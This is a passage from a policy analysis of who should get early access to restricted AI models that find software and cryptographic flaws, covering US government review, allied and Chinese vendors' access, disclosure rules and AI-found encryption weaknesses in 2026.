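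A public limit for AI is harder to write. Laws and bills have often used the amount of computing used in training, because developers know that figure in advance. De Mooy warns that it works only as a first screen, since later refinement can add dangerous skills with very little computing. For example, a threshold based on the original training run would have treated GLM-5.3 and the weaker GLM-5.2 alike, since Z.ai says they share a base model. De Mooy would combine a public screen with tests of the model's abilities and checks for later changes.

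Keeping the framework secret also favours the companies that have read it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A large company that knows what reviewers want can schedule its launch accordingly. A smaller rival has to guess, and its customers may ask why the government hasn't approved its model.

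### Why the framework leaves out open models

At the August meeting, the government told companies that it would not start voluntary tests of open-weight models for now. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the exemption the next day in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

Review before release matters most for open models, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. But the open models closest to the frontier come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot AI, which have little reason to wait for a voluntary American process. Reviewing only American open models would delay their release, while attackers could still download Chinese ones. The exemption is therefore defensible, but it limits what the framework can achieve. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 within a month of the meeting, and no trusted partner had received it through the US process.

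Some American developers of open models also dislike the exemption. Nolan reports that they don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to, and that some fear customers will prefer closed models because the government appears to endorse them.

### Whether a voluntary process has become a licence

Critics with very different politics say that the administration has created a licensing system without admitting it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that the result looked like a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached a similar conclusion.

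Their argument rests more on what happened in June than on the order itself. No single step forced a company to get permission. But OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks after Anthropic lost its best models overnight, and any company would have noticed the connection. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gao that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk.

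Lawyers can fairly argue that the distinction still matters. According to Just Security, a legal and policy site, a mandatory permit system would need authority from Congress, and courts would probably block one created without it. A company that refused to submit a model would not break any rule in the order. But the government did not need the order to take a model off the market, because the June directive relied on export powers.

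The present arrangement lacks features of a normal licence, such as written conditions and a way to appeal, which may make it worse for developers than open licensing. It has not stopped frontier releases. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on general sale in September and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, so companies have evidently learned how to satisfy the government, although the public still doesn't know what that requires.

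The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It worries mainly that the government could use the same secret power for other purposes, such as accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democratic one. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but outsiders would have trouble finding out because the list of partners is secret.

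### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse

The clearinghouse opened on 14 July, 12 days after its deadline, under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse was already receiving reports of flaws from several industries, ranking them and coordinating checks. It promised unprecedented speed and scale but did not say how many flaws had been reported or fixed.

According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury houses the programme, called Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported the next day that the administration had not said who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. It also noted that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs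 but does not order companies to make them.

Coordination could still save time for people who have little of it, for example if the programme merges duplicate reports and tells a water utility which three patches to install this week. But it can't supply more maintainers, which is probably one reason the experts Geller interviewed doubted its larger promises.

A clearinghouse also creates a single list of serious unpatched flaws, which is what attackers most want. The NSA helped form Gold Eagle, and the launch announcement included no rule against an agency exploiting what it learns there. The US process for deciding whether to reveal a flaw may not prevent this, since it exempts flaws that outside researchers have reported. A company deciding whether to send its findings to Gold Eagle would want a written promise that agencies won't exploit them.

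### From a moral commitment to three bills

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in late September, after a meeting with Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls, which leaves the companies regulating themselves. By December they had agreed dates with a White House task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

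These auditors could also help with early access, for example by checking whether a developer turned away small applicants that met its own rules, but nothing announced so far gives them that job. The task force also does not include CISA. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts said this could make it harder to work with infrastructure operators, who know CISA far better than they know the White House.

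In August, five Democratic senators demanded that the White House disclose the standards it was using and the basis for the action against Anthropic. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

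*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills that existed by early December, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Who tests the models | What a developer needs before release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard to meet |
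| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | To meet government safety standards |

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act when it began in July, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). By December Obernolte, its leading Republican, had not formally joined Lori Trahan's revised version. The SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, nearly four times as long as the gap between Glasswing and GLM-5.3.

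Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. That would at least give developers a procedure they could read. But as Hashim and colleagues describe them, the bills are mainly about whether a developer may release a model. Passing one would not necessarily settle which hospitals, software companies or volunteers get to use the model first.

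### Four possible deciders

Suppose Calread's two volunteers want to use a restricted model for a month to search their whole library. The developer could decide whether to let them, as in the spring of 2026, or the government or an independent body could. A fourth option is to publish criteria and admit any applicant who meets them.

| Decider | Speed | Accountability | Risk of capture | Appeal |
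|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Fast | Weak, beyond what it chooses to publish | Its own sales | Apply to a rival developer |
| Government | Very fast to stop a model, slower to admit users | Strong in principle, weak while the rules are secret | Large companies, party politics and spy agencies | No published route |
| Independent body | Slow to set up | Depends on its charter | Whoever pays for it | Can be part of its design |
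| Published criteria | Fast in clear cases | Anyone can compare decisions with the criteria | Whoever writes them | Easy to argue, but someone must hear it |

The developer can probably approve defenders faster than the government or an independent body could. Anthropic aims to decide on ordinary defensive access within two days, and it already has the logs and account controls to supervise the people it admits. The government stopped Fable 5 in an evening, but its own cyber defence agency got Mythos Preview nearly two months after the NSA did. An independent body would first need staff who could tell a real security team from a convincing fake.

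De Mooy found in August that roughly 100 organisations had access and that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them, even though the government should be the most accountable chooser, since it answers to Congress and voters. The administration had also reportedly told CAISI, the federal testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models. CAISI still published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with its British counterpart that summer, so the instruction apparently had exceptions. De Mooy wants figures at least once a year on how many models the government reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended, none of which would help someone build an exploit.

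Anyone who chooses the defenders is open to capture, meaning that the people they are supposed to judge or serve come to control them. A developer has a reason to favour the customers who will pay most later. Officials hear mostly from the large companies they invite to meetings. Google's Kent Walker has proposed an independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits. If a similar body decided who got early access, it could be reluctant to overrule the companies that funded it. A compulsory fee on all developers, which no single company could withdraw, would reduce that problem.

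Criteria can also be captured. A rule that every applicant must have an expensive security certificate would suit established firms and exclude the Calread volunteers. Applicants to the Linux mailing list for embargoed flaws instead need a year's public record of prompt fixes, which takes good work but little money. Attackers can learn to fake published criteria such as a photo ID or a company registration, but a year of useful fixes to real software is much harder to fake, and an attacker would have to improve the software along the way.

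Appeals matter most when there is no alternative to the decision-maker. UK banks without Mythos could turn to OpenAI, but a developer's customers have no alternative to the US government when it restricts a model. De Mooy proposes that developers should receive a written explanation of any restriction, redacted only where national security requires it, and be able to appeal to a different authority. She also proposes that a model should be released if the government has not acted by the review deadline. The government, which controls the pace of the review, would then bear the consequences of delay, but a dangerous model could be released if reviewers were short of staff.

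A government is the natural choice to decide whether a model is too dangerous for general release, under a law that sets the grounds and a time limit. That decision may depend on secret intelligence, and a mistake could harm people who never chose to use the model. Confirming that someone is really a Calread volunteer is a separate decision that needs no secret intelligence. A developer can check that quickly against published criteria, and an independent body could hear complaints from anyone the developer refuses.

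The complaints body would have to answer volunteers quickly. A 30-day wait would use up about a fifth of a head start as long as Mythos Preview's, and the volunteers would still have to find the flaws and write the patches.

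## Allies, foreign vendors and software from rival states

Most widely used software has users in many countries, so whoever chooses which defenders get a model early also decides which countries can search that software for vulnerabilities first. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that Mythos Preview initially went mainly to US companies, banks and government agencies, though Britain's AI Security Institute could also test it.

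### Allied governments and banks

No EU government had access to the model that spring, when euro-area finance ministers were preparing to discuss it. A senior EU official said governments were hearing only rumours about what it could do, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*.

By mid-April the European Central Bank (ECB) was gathering information to question banks about how prepared they were, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports that on 21 April Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said all relevant institutions should have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions". Smaller cloud companies had made a similar complaint about Intel's early warnings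 in 2018.

In July the ECB gave the heads of the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to submit plans for defending against AI-enabled attacks, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*. The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* concludes that monthly patching is no longer fast enough. A bank can patch faster without Mythos, but other organisations' patches won't fix software the bank wrote itself.

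Politicians focused on access to Mythos. Japan already had access while Europe was still waiting, according to Startmag's *Why European banks fear Claude Mythos from Anthropic*. Anthropic declined to attend a European Parliament session on 6 May because of the short notice. Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak called this "extremely worrying" in Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*. Spain described the talks as deadlocked, and the French bank BNP Paribas began working with Mistral, a French AI developer, on a European alternative. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered the EU its new model.

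Anthropic's June expansion reached organisations in more than 15 countries. CPO Magazine reports that NATO, Samsung, the South Korean phone company SK Telecom and South Korea's internet security agency, KISA, confirmed they were joining. Halder's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* also lists the chipmaker SK Hynix, but only as a reported member.

Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to its Mythos model, but the terms were not settled. One open question was how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems when European bodies used the model. An ENISA source told Agence Europe that the agency's access to Mythos had not yet been confirmed (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*).

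The US then banned foreign users. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept Mythos Preview, while ENISA was cut off. ENISA's terms were unsettled, so it may have lost a promise of access rather than a working account. When the US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved US organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The shutdown strengthened a worry among US allies, described in Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026), that depending on American technology had become a strategic weakness.

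On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The confirmation came 156 days after the Glasswing announcement and about two weeks after GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download. ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). It had received Astra within about a week of the model's release (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*).

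The EU had gained some leverage by then, because its AI Act's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August. The Commission had said it would use those rules to seek access if necessary, but it hasn't said whether they helped.

ENISA's version was already out of date. It did not have Mythos 5.1, and according to one insider, neither did the British institute. The Commission and ENISA are now designing a European system for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

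Other foreign defenders have been able to apply for Mythos through Anthropic's verification programme since October. The published terms contain no nationality rule, and Anthropic accepts a national identity card as proof of identity, so a European hospital can apply in much the same way as an American one. But a European company that wants the top tier, for example to test attacks on a power grid, has to pass a review that involves the US government. Allies also can't tell what they will get under the American framework for new models. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

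### Whether a Chinese vendor counts as a defender

IAPS's proposal rates defenders by how much depends on them and how well they protect themselves. A Chinese maker of popular routers could score well on both, and its American and European customers usually can't get a fix from anyone else. Intel evidently reasoned this way when it told Lenovo and Alibaba about Meltdown early.

Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to sell to companies controlled through their ownership from countries where it doesn't sell, such as China. The ban covers any company more than 50% owned by firms based in those countries, wherever the company operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they might use Anthropic's models to train competing ones.

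The ownership test is simple to apply, but it disregards who uses a company's products. Read literally, it would exclude Volvo Cars, a Swedish company whose majority owner, Geely, is based in Hangzhou, China. Volvo's software runs in cars across Europe and America.

Denying a company access to the model is easier to defend than refusing to tell it about flaws in its products. Mythos Preview can test compiled programs without the source code, so someone else can search a Chinese router's software and send the maker the results. Chinese companies can also run GLM-5.3 themselves. But if nobody tells the maker about a flaw, its customers may never get a patch.

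Open-source projects are hard to sort by country. Alibaba developed Apache Dubbo, a toolkit that lets programs on different computers call one another, and then gave it to the Apache Software Foundation, a US charity. Many of the people who know Dubbo's code best work for Chinese companies, and some of them will probably see any flaw reported to the project.

### China's two-day reporting rule

According to the lawyers Duan and Xie, three Chinese ministries and regulators jointly issued the rule in July 2021, and it took effect that September. A supplier that discovers a flaw in its product must check it immediately and report it to the industry ministry within two days. If the flaw is in another company's component, the supplier must also notify that company, according to the law firm Garrigues. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, still lists the two-day reporting duty.

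China's rule requires suppliers to report vulnerabilities to the state within two days, but only encourages independent researchers to report them. It also forbids researchers to give unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. Other accounts describe the reporting duty differently. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) says the rule covers any vulnerability discovered in China, while Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China* describes a duty on organisations that do business there.

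Chinese companies face pressure to tell their government promptly about software flaws they find. In late 2021, an Alibaba engineer privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used in a vast number of programs, to the Apache Software Foundation. This followed the practice of coordinated disclosure and benefited users around the world. China's industry ministry then suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

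Several sources say that Chinese hackers get to use what companies report:

| Source | Finding |
|---|---|
| Recorded Future's *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* | Before the rule existed, China's civilian intelligence ministry probably checked serious flaws for their use in hacking before a national database published them |
| USCC's *China’s Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a US congressional commission | The same ministry exploits flaws that others submit to the government |
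| Microsoft's 2022 report, as The Strategist describes it | Fears that China would stockpile reported flaws have probably come true |
| An Atlantic Council study, in The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’* | The government shares reported flaws with state-sponsored hackers |

Together these are good evidence that state hackers can see the reports, but weaker evidence of how often they use them. Microsoft based its conclusion partly on Chinese groups using more zero-days in the rule's first full year, but those groups might also have found more flaws themselves, or Microsoft might have got better at noticing attacks. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* says the system likely sustains one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws. Outsiders can't check that, or how many flaws the US government keeps.

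### Europe's 24-hour duty

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report flaws to public authorities, wherever the companies are based. A Chinese router maker with European customers has to follow both Chinese and EU reporting rules.

| | China's 2021 rule | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws a vendor must report | Any it discovers in its products | Those that attackers are already using |
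| Deadline | Two days | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for more detail |
| Who receives the report | The industry ministry | A national cyber response team and ENISA |

By the time a vendor reports a flaw to the EU, at least one attacker already has it, so a leaked report does less damage. The Chinese rule also collects flaws that nobody has used yet, which are the most valuable to spies.

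The European reporting duty is still somewhat risky, because a report can arrive weeks before a patch. In 2023 dozens of security experts warned EU lawmakers that a collection of unpatched flaws would attract thieves and tempt governments to spy with it. Under the final Act, a national team may delay passing a report to other countries if sharing it would be dangerous.

The duty to report covers only flaws known to have been exploited, so it does little to track what AI finds. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws it credited to Anthropic, so vendors would not have had to report the other 440.

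### One router flaw, four choices

Suppose a security team at a Dutch hospital uses an approved AI model to examine a router made by Suyuan, an invented company in Shenzhen. Small offices and clinics in China, Europe and America use the same router. The team finds that anyone on the internet can take control of it by sending a malformed request to its settings page. Nobody seems to have exploited this. Owners can protect themselves by blocking outside access to the page, but some need that access to manage routers in distant offices.

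| Whom the team tells | Who gets protection | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Suyuan | Everyone who installs the patch | Chinese hackers may learn of the flaw before the patch exists |
| A coordinating centre, which then tells Suyuan | The same people, and perhaps some important users earlier | The extra step takes time |
| Only users in allied countries | Those users, if they block the page | The warning leaks and no patch exists |
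| Nobody | The hospital, if it replaces its own routers | Somebody else finds the flaw |

If the team tells Suyuan about a flaw on day 0, the industry ministry should know by day 2. If Suyuan releases a patch on day 14, about as long as serious flaws took under Glasswing, state hackers could have 12 days before the patch is available. At Verizon's median of 43 days, half of the affected organisations would have installed it by day 57. The team can shorten the 12-day gap by sending Suyuan a tested fix with its report. If that brings the patch forward to day 5, the gap falls to three days.

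Before contacting Suyuan, a coordinating centre such as CERT/CC can test the advice to block the settings page and check whether other companies' routers contain the same code. Shared code is common because manufacturers buy software from the same suppliers. This preparation might take five days, during which users stay exposed to attackers who find the flaw independently. But the ministry's two-day deadline doesn't start until Suyuan learns of the flaw, so the centre could have a warning ready before it starts. Suyuan may not trust a centre that receives US government money, and it could reasonably ask whether the NSA has seen the report.

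Warning only allied users keeps the report from the ministry at first, but it works only with a very small group. At the invented leak rate used earlier, 0.1% per organisation per week, 50 recipients would have about an 18% chance of a leak within four weeks. With 5,000 recipients, a leak within one week would be almost certain. Suyuan would still have no patch when the leak happened. Chinese companies that learned of the secret warning would also have less reason to help foreign projects the way Alibaba's engineer helped Log4j.

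Telling no one about the flaw is the worst choice for almost everyone. Attackers may well find it within a year, as with a flaw that the NSA keeps secret, and customers will have no protection when they do. Suyuan's European reporting duty wouldn't help until the company learned that attacks had begun.

The hospital should probably use a coordinating centre that tells Suyuan as soon as a warning is ready. On the same day, the centre could publish advice to block the settings page, without explaining why. The advice would protect users in China as well, but it would also give attackers a hint, as the announcement of the DNS flaw did in 2008. Publishing is worth that risk if most owners can block the page quickly. If they can't, the centre should warn a few critical operators privately and push for a fast patch.

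How much the Chinese state gains from the report depends on what it could have found on its own. If GLM-5.3 finds the flaw whenever someone has it examine the router's software, telling Suyuan reveals very little. The team could test this on its own computers before deciding.

### What disclosure policies leave open

Published disclosure policies mostly set deadlines. CERT/CC normally publishes a vulnerability 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor. Google's Project Zero gives vendors 90 days, and Anthropic gives open-source maintainers the same for now. None of the three sets a different timetable for a vendor that has to tell its government about a flaw within two days.

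CERT/CC's policy allows it to warn operators of critical infrastructure before publication if it believes they are at risk, which would cover some of Suyuan's users. The terms of Anthropic's verification programme let approved users carry out coordinated disclosure independently, but give no guidance for cases where the vendor is in a rival state. The Dutch team would therefore be allowed to look for the flaw without knowing whom to tell. US export rules on hacking technology exempt vulnerability disclosure, though sanctions on a particular company could still complicate matters.

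Microsoft has come closest to a rule by giving security partners in countries such as China only general descriptions of flaws. That can be enough for an antivirus company, which needs to recognise an attack, but Suyuan can't repair its router from a general description.

For such vendors, a disclosure policy could require finders to prepare a workaround before making contact and to assume that state hackers will know of the flaw two days later. The same precautions should apply to any government that collects unpatched flaws and breaks into computers, including the US government. A rule aimed only at China would give Chinese vendors a good reason to distrust the reports they receive.

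## AI-found weaknesses in cryptography: telling defenders first when no quick patch exists

In late 2026, AI companies found weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. Suyuan could fix its router with one patch, but no single company could fix these weaknesses because a vast number of products use the same mathematics. Unreleased models had found the most important ones. Outsiders already had no access to those models, so the companies had to decide whom to tell about the findings, and when.

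### What the mathematics protects

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open network. It also allows digital signatures, which prove that a website belongs to a particular bank or that an update comes from Microsoft. Both uses depend on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply 101 by 113, but getting from 11,413 back to the two primes takes some searching. With primes hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer do it in a reasonable time. RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, relies on this problem. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different one that allows much shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems.

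Post-quantum cryptography is supposed to withstand quantum computers. The leading family of methods uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. One lattice problem amounts to solving equations that are slightly wrong. The equations 2*x* + *y* = 8 and *x* + *y* = 5 are easy to solve, giving *x* = 3 and *y* = 2. But when there are hundreds of unknowns and each equation contains a small unknown error, the usual methods fail because they magnify the errors. The US standards agency NIST chose structured lattices, whose equations follow a repeating pattern, for ML-KEM, its standard for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, its standard for signatures. The pattern makes the keys smaller, but it might also help an attacker.

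Replacing the old systems takes years. A browser can't use a new method until the website supports it too, and manufacturers have built the old methods into equipment that may be hard to update. Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026) that US agencies have until 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement, until 2031 for signatures and until 2035 to finish. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) describes a similar timetable that NIST published on 27 October.

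### The lattice attack of 30 November

Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography on 30 November. An internal research version of Claude found the results, and a computer checked the proofs. Three of the papers support the security of lattice systems, while the fourth describes a new quantum attack on some structured lattices (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

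The attack's running time grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers had expected. As a simplified illustration, suppose an attack on a problem of size *n* takes *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. For an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps, the same doubling would raise it from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

The real attack needs vastly more computation than this illustration suggests. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need far fewer operations, but still far too many to be practical. The new attack's advantage also appears as *n* grows, whereas the standards keep *n* at 256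 and get their extra security in another way.

The group still took the result seriously because the attack exploits the repeating pattern that NIST's standards use. It expects someone to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether improvements will make the standards easier to break. It advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, since a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources. It also wanted NIST to approve alternatives based on different mathematics.

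NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to speed up the switch to them and planned a faster timetable for retiring the old systems, 37 days after publishing the previous timetable.

Several members of the review group had received the results on 16 November and had 14 days to study them. Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group's 21 members serve in a personal capacity. An Anthropic employee publicised the group but said it was independent. Although there was nothing to patch, the early access meant that an informed assessment came out alongside the papers, after two weeks of rumours, including false claims that AI had broken RSA.

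### Two findings with easier remedies

Earlier in 2026, an Anthropic researcher working with Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature system. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* says the company told HAWK's authors in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. The authors had weeks to check the mathematics, and withdrew HAWK 17 hours after publication, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. HAWK was only a candidate for standardisation, so no large group of users had to switch to another system.

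Google DeepMind's November work was on 1,024-bit RSA keys, an old size that some systems still use. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) reports that AI agents guided by human experts found both weaknesses within weeks. One gets around older protections for digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking 1,024-bit keys in bulk. Short keys may be hard to replace in old systems, but longer ones have been available for many years. Publishing the weaknesses therefore gives owners who should already have switched to longer keys a reason to do so.

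### The weaknesses that remain secret

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". Many people linked this to Anthropic's lattice papers, but Britain's cyber defence agency, the NCSC, said the next day that the two were separate. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

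On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. Their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), says the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, that NIST's post-quantum standards don't share them, and that the public faces no immediate danger. The companies didn't name any algorithm or disclose their methods or exactly when they found the weaknesses.

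The three US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA, in its own notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). These descriptions are hard to reconcile, but both could be true if an attack is expensive and only a few governments could carry it out. That would fit Whitehouse's statement that he did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery.

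| Finding | Who knew before the public | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | HAWK's authors, the US government and industry partners | Weeks for the authors |
| Attack on structured lattices | Several members of the review group, and the US government | 14 days for the reviewers |
| Weaknesses in cryptography now in use | The US government, the NCSC and at least one company, Cloudflare | Undisclosed, and the details are still secret |

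The NCSC learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had been briefed. Soghoian, a security and privacy researcher, understands that the outside experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy. Cloudflare and seven other large companies backed the NSA's advice the day it came out, so they probably saw it in advance, but not all eight necessarily knew what the weaknesses were.

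*NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic has kept its cryptography research on hold since October at the NSA's request. If the discovery prompted that request, the NSA knew about it at least a month before the public warning, but the agency may have had other reasons, such as the general progress of AI in mathematics.

### What the warning gave away

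In its guidance, the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to look for particular algorithms, including most elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. It did not call any of the algorithms it listed broken, and it accepted 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap.

The same day, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, published a guess at the secret. He reasoned that if P-384 and RSA were acceptable for now, the problem was probably with 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a large share of web connections. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) called these curves "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

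| Source | What may be affected | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Valsorda | 256-bit elliptic curves | The NSA's list |
| Bruce Schneier, a security writer | P-256, one of those curves | An unnamed source |
| Prince | RSA and elliptic curves, as a precaution | A briefing whose contents are secret |

The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving an algorithm out doesn't imply that it is insecure. None of the listed algorithms were approved for the most sensitive US systems even before the discovery. But Google then announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites, if they use P-256 keys. Google gave them only 102 days to change, which makes Valsorda's guess more plausible without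 confirming it.

Attackers can use the same clues. In 2008 the announcement of a DNS patch helped an outsider find the flaw within 51 hours, but most administrators could install that patch at once. A government with a capable model can now concentrate on 256-bit curves while thousands of organisations are still listing where they use them. Attackers would have learned that the search was worth the effort even from a warning that named no algorithm.

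Vagueness also harms defenders. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to judge the threat, while cryptocurrency prices plunged. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush the switch and break important systems. A bank that doesn't know whether the problem is RSA, elliptic curves or both may also replace the wrong thing first.

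Anthropic and OpenAI could name the affected algorithms and keep the method secret. If Valsorda is right, this would help ordinary administrators a lot and give well-informed attackers little new information. If he is wrong, attackers following a false lead would learn where the real weakness is. Outsiders don't know whether he is right, so they can't judge whether the present secrecy does more good than harm.

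### Why the length of secrecy is hard to set

An ordinary embargo can end when a patch is ready. Post-quantum standards already exist, so the equivalent for cryptography would be when most important systems have switched to them. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to move their systems by the first half of 2027, about seven months after the warning. The deadline for the most important British systems is the end of 2030, about 49 months after the warning, and the NCSC has not brought that deadline forward.

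Suppose a hostile party has a 2% chance each month of finding the same weakness. The chance that they find it is 13% over seven months and 63% over 49 months. If better models raise the monthly chance to 10%, those figures become 52% and 99%. These rates are invented, but they show that secrecy might protect a company that moves quickly and would probably fail to protect the slowest organisations. Open-weight models trail the best public models by roughly four to seven months at hacking. These discoveries came from unreleased models, so attackers may need somewhat longer than that to reproduce them, but probably not four years.

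Attackers can also copy encrypted traffic today and decrypt it when a method becomes available. If a hospital sends a patient's records in 2026 and they must stay private for 20 years, switching to new encryption in 2027 doesn't protect the copy an attacker already has. If the method becomes public in 2030, anyone with that copy may be able to read it 16 years too early. This is a reason to keep the method secret for longer than an ordinary flaw, even after most systems have switched.

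Much of the best protection was in place before the weakness was discovered. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) explains that current browsers can combine an elliptic curve with ML-KEM when they agree on a key, so an eavesdropper has to break both. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. If the secret weakness affects the curve, ML-KEM still protects those connections. The move to post-quantum digital signatures is further behind, and an attacker who can forge signatures could impersonate a website or send out a malicious update.

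### A first look for the NSA

The NSA is considering rules that would let it see important AI code-breaking results first, according to the Reuters report. The rules would also require security clearances for people in the industry who do such sensitive work, and limit commercial users' searches for weaknesses. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused such research.

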